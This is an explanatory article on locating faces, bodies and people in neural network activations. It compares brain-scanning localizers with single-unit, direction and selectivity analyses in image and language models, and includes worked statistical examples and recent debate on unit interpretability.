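# Locating faces, bodies and people in neural network activations

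## What does it mean to locate a face, a body or a person in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bicycle", through a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the structure of this sequence, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers used in the arithmetic. Training runs the network on many examples and shifts each weight slightly up or down, whichever improves the output. A network that handles pictures of people, or text about them, ends up carrying information about faces, bodies and individuals in the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, but nobody decides where. To locate a face, a body or a person in the network is to find out which of those numbers carry the information, and in what combination.

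### One photograph on its way through a network

Take a photograph of a woman standing beside a bicycle. It enters an image network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer takes them in. A layer is one stage of the calculation, and it consists of units, which many papers call artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and in many designs replaces a negative result with zero. For inputs x₁, x₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b, the unit computes

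a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The result, a, is the unit's activation for this photograph. A different photograph gives the unit a different activation, but the weights, which were set during training, stay the same.

A unit in an early layer typically covers a few neighbouring pixels, and its activation might be high where there is an edge at a certain slant. Each later layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Deeper units cover more of the picture and can respond to more complicated things, such as a texture, a wheel or a face. The last layer gives one score per label, and "bicycle" should get the highest. If "person" is not among the labels, the woman may not appear in the output at all. Earlier layers can still contain information about her, since people and bicycles often appear together. Language models also have layers, units and activations, but their input is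 text cut into short pieces.

Suppose one of the deeper layers has 4,096 units. The photograph produces 4,096 activations in that layer. Listed in a fixed order, they form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in that space is a set of weights, one per unit. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which measures how far the photograph lies along that direction. A single unit is the special case where the weight is one on that unit and zero on all the others.

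### Four targets

The photograph of the woman contains at least four things one might look for, and they are easy to confuse because ordinary pictures of people contain all four.

The category "face" covers any face, perhaps including a cartoon's. The category "body" covers torsos and limbs, with or without a head. A photograph of a woman from behind shows her body but not her face, while a passport photograph shows her face and little of her body. The whole person is a third target, because both photographs show a person, whereas a shop-window dummy has a body but is not a person. The fourth target is a particular individual, such as this woman, across haircuts, ages and camera angles, and in a language model perhaps across her name, her job title and a description of her.

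Each target needs its own comparison. Locating faces in general requires comparing pictures of faces with pictures of everything else. That comparison can't distinguish one person from another because it groups all faces together, so locating an individual requires comparing many pictures of that person with many pictures of other people.

### What brain scanning found

Much of the vocabulary that researchers apply to networks comes from neuroscientists, who faced a similar problem with the human brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Blood flow increases where the tissue is active. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, showed people faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of 15 people, they found a patch in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that was significantly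 more active for faces than for the objects.

One such comparison has several possible explanations, since people may simply pay more attention to faces. The team therefore located the patch in each person first, then measured its response in new comparisons, with groups of five people: intact against scrambled two-tone faces, faces against houses, faces with the hair concealed against human hands, and a matching task on faces against one on hands. The response to faces was stronger each time. The comparisons with hands count against the idea that the patch responds to anything human. The patch became known as the fusiform face area, or FFA. Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, attributes the paper's influence less to its particular findings than to its method and the picture of the mind it led to.

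In 2001 Paul Downing and colleagues reported an area for bodies, the extrastriate body area (EBA). MIT News described it as lying on the side of the brain, just inside the skull behind the ears. The area responded strongly to feet, elbows, silhouettes and stick figures, much less to stick figures with rearranged parts, and no more to a human face than to an inanimate object. Later work identified the fusiform body area (FBA), in the same fold as the FFA. In *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006) scanned 12 people as they viewed scenes and 19 categories of object, and found that the FFA was still selective for faces and the EBA for bodies.

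Consistent anatomy made these areas much easier to locate. Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, reports that they lie in roughly the same place in virtually every neurologically intact person and respond about twice as strongly to their preferred category as to anything else. A researcher can therefore run a short localizer scan (a standard set of pictures with a statistical test) on a new volunteer and know roughly where to look for the result. "Virtually every" is slightly too strong if each hemisphere is counted separately. Among 19 people, Rosenke, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex*, found the rear part of the FFA in 17 left and 15 right hemispheres, the FBA in 14 and 13, and each of the three patches that make up the EBA in 15 to 17 on either side. They accepted only clusters in anatomically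 plausible places, so their method already relied on prior knowledge of where the areas lie. The resulting atlas predicts the areas' locations in people who cannot do a localizer scan.

Brain scanning has been less help in locating whole persons and particular individuals. The localizer in *Linear Representation of Emotions in Whole Persons* included whole persons as a separate category, alongside faces, bodies and objects, but the analysis defined its regions from the responses to faces and bodies and had no region for whole persons as such. Kanwisher notes that the strength of the FFA's response correlates, trial by trial, with people's success both at detecting a face and at identifying whose it is. So the FFA has something to do with identity, but this doesn't show that the brain has a separate place for each acquaintance.

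### How settled the brain's map is

Locating a face, a body or a person in a neural network means less than the three abbreviations suggest, and it means least for bodies. *From localization to distribution* (Smekal, Beckers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 233 articles on the EBA. Of the 189 that located the area with their own materials, more than a quarter used something other than still pictures of bodies or body parts, including basketball moves, speech sounds and words for actions. The review also collected 768 sets of coordinates for the area, and those in the right hemisphere were spread over 64 millimetres from back to front.

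Some of this scatter arises because a number of studies labelled a region "EBA" without running a localizer. So Smekal and colleagues also scanned people themselves, using one-second films of bodies, faces and objects and scrambled versions of each. Under a strict comparison, bodies against all the rest, they found the right EBA in 14 of 18 people and the left in 11. It lay in the same groove of the brain in all but one of the people in whom they found it, which is more consistent than expected from the literature. But its size depended heavily on the comparison. When bodies only had to produce a stronger response than scrambled bodies, the left area in the group analysis grew almost fourteenfold, from 2,488 to 34,456 cubic millimetres. They conclude that the EBA is a highly connected region whose behaviour varies with task and context, and that "a visual area for bodies" is too simple a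 description of it.

In *Face, eye, and body selective responses in fusiform gyrus and adjacent cortex*, recordings from electrodes inside the skull showed selective sites spread widely over the lower surface of the brain, although the centres of the clusters matched the areas known from fMRI. The paper suggests that averaging over people emphasizes where their selective sites overlap most and hides how much people differ.

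A selective response in one place can also have causes throughout the brain. In *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex*, Cocuzza, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2024) used scans of 352 people to model each region's response as activity arriving from other regions, weighted by connection strengths estimated while the people were at rest. Flows from the first visual area of the cortex were enough to produce selectivity for faces and for bodies in the model, and flows from the whole cortex increased it. This was a simulation based on measured connections, and the researchers did not intervene on any brain. In an artificial network, though, the same point holds by construction, because the response of a "face unit" is computed from a weighted sum of inputs from other units.

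### Why a network has no map

Someone looking for the FFA can start at the fusiform gyrus, but a network has no equivalent starting place. Units 812 and 813 are neighbours only in the software's list of a layer's units, and ordinary training does nothing to make them respond to similar things. Many image networks are a partial exception, because they repeat each kind of unit at every position in the picture, and the copies keep the picture's layout. You can use that layout to find where in the photograph a face is, but not which kind of unit responds to faces.

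A location found in one network does not carry over to another, either. If you swap two units in a layer along with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same outputs, so training does not favour either arrangement. Training usually starts from random weights, and two runs of the same design on the same pictures can put the same information in different units, or in different mixtures of units. Depth is a rough guide to location, since early layers tend to handle edges and late ones objects, but researchers have to search within the layer again for each trained network.

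However, measurements of a network are far better than brain scans. Each voxel in a scan combines the signals of many nerve cells, and volunteers get tired. In a network, a researcher can read every unit exactly, for as many pictures as computing time allows, and can switch any unit off and back on.

### What a search can turn up

The simplest possible result is a single unit with a high activation for faces and a low one for everything else. The next simplest is a group of units that all do this to some degree, much as the FFA is a group of voxels. But a concept can be present in a layer without any unit that looks like it. Here is an invented layer with two units and four photographs:

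| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Face B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| House | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Neither unit alone separates the faces from the objects. Unit 1 is higher for the house than for face A, and unit 2 is higher for both objects than for face A. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 separates the faces from the objects in all four pictures. This subtraction is a direction, with weights of 1 and −1. Someone who tested only single units would conclude that this layer has no information about faces. Researchers can look for such a direction with labelled examples. They can also split a large table of activations into a few recurring patterns, or components, without labels, and then check whether one of them is associated with faces.

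### What counts as evidence

Whatever the search turns up, three different claims are possible about it, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the unit or direction responds to the concept. Even this depends on the comparison, as the EBA's changing size showed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminable spatial patterns of activation for faces and bodies*, scanned 21 people looking at faces, bodies and houses. In the right fusiform gyrus 1,808 cubic millimetres responded more to faces than to houses, and 54% of that volume also responded more to bodies than to houses. When they compared faces with bodies directly, no voxel in the gyrus responded significantly more to faces. Tested against houses alone, the whole region would have passed for a face area. (Part of the reason may be the averaging over people, which, as Kanwisher points out, makes areas look less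 selective than they are in individuals.)

A second claim is that the concept can be read from the activations, meaning that a simple classifier given only the activations can tell whether a face was in the picture. Kim and colleagues tested this on voxels that responded about equally to faces and bodies. They removed differences in the average level of activity, trained a classifier on three of the four scanning runs and tested it on the remaining one. It could tell faces from bodies, so the pattern across voxels held information beyond the average strength of the response. Testing on a held-out run is essential because a layer with 4,096 units has so many directions that, for a few hundred photographs, one of them will almost always separate any two groups, even random ones.

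Being able to read information from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. The network that labelled the bicycle might carry a good deal of information about the woman's face that no later layer uses. Testing the third claim, that changing the activations changes behaviour, can show whether the information is used. Smekal and colleagues review a brain experiment in which magnetic pulses over the EBA slowed people's responses to bodies but not to faces or other objects, while pulses over the first visual area had no such effect. The corresponding step in a network is ablation, which means setting the units or the direction to zero, or to some other neutral value, and seeing what the network gets wrong. Ablation needs the same kind of controls, because switching off enough units of any sort will damage nearly everything a network does. A loss of face recognition therefore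 means little unless the network can still recognise bicycles, and switching off an equal number of other units leaves face recognition intact.

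## Do single units stand for faces, bodies or people?

The most direct way to search is to test one unit at a time. A researcher runs the network on a set of pictures, records the unit's activation for each, and checks how well the activation separates pictures of faces from other pictures. Repeating this for every unit takes little compute, and in 2012 the method produced a well-known result.

### A face unit from unlabelled video

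Le and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network on 10 million unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos. The training objective made no reference to faces, bodies or cats. It only required the network to reconstruct each frame from its activations while keeping most of them near zero.

The team then tested the units on 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of faces and 23,974 of other things. For each unit, they set 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations and counted a picture as a face if the activation was above the threshold. A unit's score was its accuracy at its best threshold. The best unit classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "not a face" every time. On two further sets with the same proportions, the best unit for human bodies scored 76.7% and the best for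 cat faces scored 74.8%.

Choosing the best unit and threshold on the same pictures used to measure accuracy inflates the result a little, but with 37,000 pictures luck can't explain a lead of 17 points. A bigger worry is that the faces came from a collection of press photographs and the other pictures mostly from a general-purpose collection, so differences in style could have raised a unit's accuracy. The team therefore retrained the network without the frames in which a face detector had found a face. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, which suggests that exposure to faces during training produced most of the effect.

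The body result is harder to interpret because its pictures came from a benchmark for detecting pedestrians, who are upright, clothed and have heads. A unit that scores well on these pictures might respond to bodies, to whole people, or to any upright shape of about the right width. The unit was not tested on isolated body parts, which Downing's group used to test the brain's body area.

### Scoring a unit pixel by pixel

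Accuracy over whole pictures doesn't show which part a unit responds to. A unit that activates strongly for every portrait might be responding to collars. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Network Dissection* by using photographs in which annotators had already outlined and labelled objects, parts of objects, materials and textures. The labels included people and parts of the body.

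Since these networks repeat each unit across the picture, a unit gives a map of activations instead of one number. For each unit, the researchers collected the activations at all positions in all the pictures and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceeded. They enlarged each map to the size of its picture, marked the pixels above the threshold, and laid the marked pixels over the labelled ones. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the whole collection:

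IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled, or both).

Take an invented collection of three photographs with 2,000 pixels each. The top 0.5% of 6,000 pixels is 30 pixels.

| Photograph | Marked | Labelled "face" | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman facing the camera | 20 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Man in profile | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 45 | 15 | 60 |

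The unit's IoU for "face" is 15/60, or 0.25. Ten marked pixels on the bicycle lower the score, and so does the man's face, which has no marked pixels. The researchers computed the score for every label, gave the unit the label with the highest score, and called the unit a detector if that score exceeded 0.04.

That cutoff is lenient. If only 3 of the unit's 30 marked pixels had fallen on a face, the score would have been 3/72, still just above 0.04. The cutoff is low because a unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels. If people cover 5% of them, even a unit that marks only people can't score above 0.1. This puts whole people at a disadvantage compared with small things such as heads (which may include dogs' heads), so scores for the two are not directly comparable.

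In the networks that Bau and colleagues tested, early layers had more units that matched colours and textures, while later layers had more that matched objects, such as people, and parts, such as heads. They also replaced the units of a layer with random mixtures of those units. The mixtures carried the same information, but far fewer of them matched any label. So training tends to line some concepts up with individual units.

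*Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for this. If each input contains only a few concepts and activations can't be negative, the best possible code gives concepts their own units. The theory also predicts that concepts spread over several units when there are too few units for each concept to have its own.

### The unit for cats and cars

Units that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such units make it harder to locate faces, because a high activation doesn't show which of these things is in the picture.

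The leading explanation has been superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with two units, whose activations may be negative, can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

face = (1, 0), bicycle = (−½, √3/2), house = (−½, −√3/2).

A later layer reads a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. A picture of a face gives the activations (1, 0), so the reading for "face" is 1, and the readings for "bicycle" and "house" are both −½, which become zero. A picture with a face and a bicycle gives (½, √3/2), and the readings for both drop to ½. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. Layers with thousands of units have room for a great many directions that barely overlap.

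The first unit in this example has the same activation, −½, for a bicycle and for a house. This match is arbitrary, because rotating all three directions by the same angle would have worked just as well. If networks store faces like this, a layer can have a direction for "face" without having a face unit.

However, polysemantic units may also have causes other than superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several. One is that a layer has enough room for all its concepts but their directions don't line up with its units, as in the earlier example where subtracting one unit from another separated the faces from the objects. Still, many researchers stopped studying units and turned to sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that these can split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic units into simpler features.

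### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 essay that made the cat-and-car unit famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published on 15 October 2026, he argues that he and his co-authors had misread the unit. He looked again at the pictures that activate it most and concluded that they share a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) that the unit also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

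The dobermann is the most useful picture in that list because its face is the wrong shape, which is evidence against calling this an animal-face unit. Someone who compared animal faces with furniture might have called it that. Network Dissection would not have helped, since it can only return labels for things that people have outlined, and nobody had outlined V shapes.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. HeadTopics reports in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) that the new version clarifies that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. This claim is weaker than saying the unit "is" a V-shape unit, and it is compatible with the old description. The difference hardly matters for finding cats, because a high activation might mean a car under either description.

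Cammarata also argues against superposition in InceptionV1 on grounds that don't depend on how one describes a picture. The 2020 essay included a circuit in which a car unit fed into a set of dog units, and it interpreted this as the network storing information about the car in those units for later units to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit recovers it. He also trained versions of the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the units in the improved version's last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

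He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit extends from one pattern to related ones during training and ends up responding to something different from its first pattern. One language-model unit first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

### Counting the clean units in language models

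The essay's most quoted numbers come from language models. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 units counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that, using modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those units. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

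The sampling error on 70% of 500 is only about four percentage points either way. Who decides what counts as one meaning, and how, matters far more. The 2023 and 2026 figures rest on different tools and standards, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A pole is also only one end, positive or negative, of a unit's range, so a unit with one job at each end would count as two clean poles although it does two things.

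Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and grants that the percentages depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what one regards as "one thing". For example, his unit for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. The threshold determines whether it counts as a unit for one man or for a group of associated things.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning unit too loose and considers several of its examples still polysemantic, according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026). He calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding part of what a unit does can't guarantee a complete picture, since a unit for pointed things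 might do something quite different in combination with another unit. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Nanda's complaint about definitions seems right to me as applied to the 90% figure, which is weak evidence because it depends on an unstated standard. A better test is whether a description of a unit predicts how the unit responds to text that wasn't used to write the description.

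### Tests since the essay

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 10 November 2026) reports tests of this kind on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on individual units and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, like houses in the brain scans of Kim and colleagues, so the description "American states" would probably pass the test even if the unit responded only to Colorado.

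In a harder test, a model predicted the unit's activation word by word from the description. The researchers switched the unit off and substituted the predicted activations, which undid 73% of the damage that replacement activations could repair. This worked for strong activations, which also matter most to the model being studied. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass raised that model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most units had a single role or one that clearly dominated, although the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

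Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied both what activates units and what units add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once. In one of their examples, a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, the unit does one thing, but it stands for a name rather than a person, so someone using it to find the evangelist would also find the program.

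Other work from the same autumn suggests that units and learned features overlap but are not interchangeable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, small networks trained to imitate one stage of a language model using a few active features at a time. Many of their features were copies of single units. The rest varied between training runs but included many interpretable concepts that no single unit represented.

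All these tests used language models, where faces appear only as words. They make it more plausible that a unit in an image network has a describable role, but they don't show that any such unit stands for faces or bodies.

### How much of a concept one unit can hold

If a unit responds only to faces across a large and varied set of pictures, a high activation is good evidence that a face is present, but a low activation may be only weak evidence that there is no face. The unit in the table above missed the man in profile entirely, though another unit in the same layer might have responded to him. Because a single accuracy figure like the 81.7% hides such misses, it is better to measure how often a face is present when the unit is active and, separately, how many faces the unit misses.

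Such gaps are more likely if Cammarata is right about what happens as networks grow. In his smaller versions of InceptionV1, one unit covers many kinds of car, while in the larger ones several units for specific cars replace it. If faces follow the same course, a larger network might have separate units for profiles, for children and for faces partly hidden by hats. Each would be easier to describe than the old face unit but would cover less of the category. A network can therefore have units that are easy to interpret without having a single unit for the whole concept.

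Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units before the model got a fact wrong, although those units generally represented concepts related to the fact. Switching off one face unit might also barely change how a network handles faces, even if the unit's description were perfect.

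## How are face and body units found with the test pictures used in brain scanning?

A localizer scan marks every voxel in the brain that passes the test. The same procedure works on a network, with units in place of voxels, and finds a group of units. If the network represents faces across many units, a search for the single best face unit would miss most of them.

### The procedure

Many studies use the fLoc picture set, which has 288 greyscale pictures in each of five categories (faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters), plus 144 scrambled pictures. The categories have similar low-level properties, such as brightness and contrast, so a unit is less likely to be classed as a face unit merely because the faces come from a different kind of photograph. This was a concern with the face unit that Le and colleagues found.

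In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) ran a network on all these pictures and recorded the activation of every unit in every layer. For each unit, they used a t test to compare the 288 activations for faces with the 288 for bodies. A t test checks whether the difference between two averages is large relative to the spread of the values. They compared faces with scenes, objects, characters and scrambled pictures in the same way. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces in all five comparisons. Body-selective units had to pass the five corresponding comparisons for bodies, so no unit could belong to both groups.

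A unit with equally high activations for faces and bodies could pass a simpler test that only compares faces with the average of all other categories, because its low activations for scenes and objects would lower that average.

Testing many units also produces many false positives. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) counted 43,264 units in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Even if none of them distinguished faces from bodies, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 2,160 by chance, half of them as responding more to faces. Prince and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate by tightening the threshold until false positives should make up no more than 5% of the units that pass.

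The layer has 256 kinds of unit, each repeated at 13 × 13 positions in the picture, and the total of 43,264 counts every copy separately. Baek and colleagues counted this way because copies at different positions differed in selectivity, even though they have the same weights. Prince and colleagues also counted copies separately. A share such as "2% of units" can therefore mean a few kinds of unit that respond to faces at every position, or many kinds that respond to them only at certain positions.

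The last step is to test the chosen units on new pictures. Prince and colleagues used 80 colour pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects. The objects in their original set were all cars and guitars, so a unit could have been chosen for responding more to faces than to cars and guitars. The new set had a much wider range of objects.

### How selective is a selective unit?

Suppose a unit's activation averages 3.0 across 80 pictures of faces and 2.5 across 80 pictures of objects. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the activations vary from picture to picture, is 0.5 in both groups.

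The t value divides the difference between the averages (m) by the uncertainty in that difference, which depends on the standard deviations (s) and the numbers of pictures (n):

t = (m_face − m_object) / √(s_face²/n_face + s_object²/n_object) = 0.5 / 0.079 ≈ 6.3.

A t of about 2 is enough for a single test at the 5% level, so the unit passes easily.

Another measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), divides the same difference by the spread itself:

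d′ = (m_face − m_object) / √((s_face² + s_object²)/2) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

If the activations follow a bell curve, a d′ of 1 means the best threshold, at 2.75, sorts only 69% of the pictures correctly.

The 2:1 rule, which comes from brain scanning, requires a unit's average activation for its preferred category to be at least twice its average for each of the others. Here the ratio is 1.2, so the unit fails. The rule only makes sense for activations that can't be negative.

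*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) requires a t above 7 in every comparison. The unit also fails this criterion, but it would pass with more pictures. When both groups have n pictures, t equals d′ × √(n/2), so a unit that responds in the same way would get a t of 12 with fLoc's 288 pictures per category. The table compares the first unit (A) with another invented unit (B), which gives zero for most pictures and a high activation for a few.

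| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for faces | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Average for objects | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| d′ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| t with 80 pictures per category | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| t with 288 pictures per category | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Ratio of averages | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Neither the 2:1 rule nor the t criterion is always the stricter one. Unit B passes the 2:1 rule but fails the t criterion with either number of pictures, while unit A fails the 2:1 rule but passes the t criterion with the full set. A t threshold also means little without the number of pictures. With 288 pictures per category, t above 7 corresponds to a d′ above 0.58.

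In brain scanning, part of the spread in a voxel's responses is measurement noise. A network gives the same activation every time it receives the same picture, so all the spread in a unit's responses comes from differences between pictures. The t value therefore describes how the unit would respond to more pictures of the same sort. Testing whether its selectivity extends further requires a different picture set.

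### Selective units without labels

Prince and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, without using the category labels. Their method, Barlow Twins, makes two distorted versions of each photograph and adjusts the network's weights so that both versions give similar outputs, while keeping the numbers within each output as independent of one another as possible.

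The trained network still had units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Deeper layers tended to have a larger total share of these units (rank correlation of 0.81) and stronger selectivity (correlation of 0.92). In fc6, the first layer in which every unit receives input from the whole picture, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of the four categories.

These fc6 units had an average t of 13.4. Given the numbers of pictures in fLoc, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1, roughly the same as unit A above. A typical "selective" unit is therefore far from a reliable detector, although some are much better.

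The units still responded strongly to their preferred categories when shown the colour pictures. The 2:1 rule was stricter than the t tests in some layers and more lenient in others, but the two methods picked out units with very similar average responses. The team also found units for all four categories after training with another label-free method, which produced fewer body units, and after ordinary training on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Switching off selective units impaired the recognition of some kinds of picture far more than others, so the network appears to use them.

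ImageNet has no "face" category, but many of its photographs include people, so a network trained on it without labels still trains on faces. Prince and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety in ImageNet's poses and social interactions may explain why the network developed very few body units. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the photographs.

The training task can change the number of selective units even when the photographs stay the same. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (Lu and Wang, 2025) compared ResNet-50, a deeper image network trained to label ImageNet photographs, with a version trained further to also produce a numerical representation of language. In one late layer, 2.01% of units were face-selective in the original and 7.01% in the language-trained version. For bodies, the shares were 1.27% and 5.34%. However,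 the units in the language-trained version were less selective on average. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, differed from the original ResNet-50 in the same ways.

The number of face units is a poor measure of how sharply a network distinguishes faces. Depth is also an unreliable guide to the share of selective units, which rose and then fell in the later layers of the original ResNet-50 but kept rising in the language-trained version.

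### Units for faces, for bodies and for both

A localizer that requires face units to respond more to faces than to bodies, and body units to respond more to bodies than to faces, excludes every unit that responds strongly to both. These might be the most interesting units for anyone looking for whole people. In *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, van Dyck and Dobs (2025) put them in a separate "mixed" group. They ran fLoc on an AlexNet trained to recognise objects in Ecoset, a photograph collection meant to reflect people's everyday surroundings better than ImageNet does. Face and body units had to pass the usual pairwise tests. A mixed unit had to respond more to faces than to every category except bodies, and more to bodies than to every category except faces.

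Face units were the most common, making up as much as about 12% of the units in a layer. Body units and mixed units each reached about 2%. Selectivity, measured as d′, increased across the layers. The units remained selective on a new set of 100 faces, 100 bodies and 100 objects.

On those new pictures, however, the three groups formed a continuum when the units were plotted by how strongly they responded to faces and to bodies. The significance threshold sets the boundaries between the groups, so a unit that falls just below it for "faces more than bodies" is counted as a mixed unit instead of a face unit. Because t grows with the number of pictures, a larger localizer would probably move some mixed units into the face or body group without any change in the network.

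Even so, the groups carried different information. Van Dyck and Dobs took equal numbers of the highest-ranked units from each group in each layer and trained simple classifiers on their activations. One task was to distinguish 100 people, using ten photographs of each, with one held out for testing. The face units and mixed units did better at this than the body units and non-selective units in the middle and late layers. The other task was to distinguish six kinds of body part, such as arms and legs, using 12 to 16 pictures of each. The body units and mixed units did better at this, but only in the middle layers.

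The identity result is a little surprising, because the localizer selects units that respond to faces in general, whether or not they distinguish one face from another. The responses of these units also varied with the person shown in a way that a classifier could use, though this doesn't mean that any unit represented a particular person.

The researchers also used the units to predict brain responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains scans of eight people viewing thousands of natural photographs. For each participant, they used about 5,000 photographs of people. They modeled each voxel's response as a weighted sum of unit activations, with few nonzero weights and no negative ones, and then measured how much each group of units improved on the predictions from the other groups. Face units added most in face areas such as the FFA, and body units added most in body areas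 such as the EBA. Mixed units contributed about equally to both. Units can predict voxel responses well without closely matching how the voxels respond, and Dipani and Ratan Murty report substantial differences between the two.

Van Dyck and Dobs suggest that the mixed units may help to recognise a whole person, but say that the units' precise role remains unclear. The localizer can't show whether they do this because its categories don't include whole people. A unit that responds to faces and bodies shown separately may be responding to a person, or only to something that faces and bodies have in common. Van Dyck and Dobs report that the pattern also held for other network designs, picture collections and training methods, but they don't show those results.

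### Do face units need training?

Baek and colleagues reported face units in untrained networks. They tested 100 versions of AlexNet with random weights, using a localizer with 200 pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer (0.58%) responded more to faces than to each of the other categories, compared with only 0.008% of units in the first layer.

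The units' average selectivity, on an index with the same formula as d′, was comparable to that of face-selective nerve cells in monkeys. The units responded less to scrambled faces and to pictures that kept only the texture of a face, which suggests that isolated features such as an eye were not enough to produce the full response. A classifier using 465 of these units detected faces nearly as well as one using the entire layer. The team concluded that random connections may be enough to produce a primitive selectivity for faces. Untrained networks also had units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including the gazania, a flower.

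Prince and colleagues also found selective units in an untrained AlexNet. In fc6, 14.6% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The selective units in the untrained network had an average t-value of 6.6, compared with 13.4 in the trained network, and their selectivity did not generalise to the colour pictures.

Dipani and Ratan Murty then tested 20 untrained networks, made from four designs with five sets of random weights each. At their usual threshold, t above 7, none met the criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. When they lowered the threshold to 3, they found selective units, but the selectivity did not consistently hold on new pictures. In all 35 trained networks they examined, however, the selected units still responded more to their preferred category when shown new pictures.

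The three papers used quite different criteria:

| | Baek and colleagues | Prince and colleagues | Dipani and Ratan Murty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures per main category | 200 | 288 | 288 |
| Threshold for each comparison | p < 0.001, no correction for the number of units | p < 0.05 after correction | t > 7, lowered to t > 3 for untrained networks |
| Smallest d′ that passes | about 0.33 | depends on the layer | 0.58, or 0.25 at the lower threshold |
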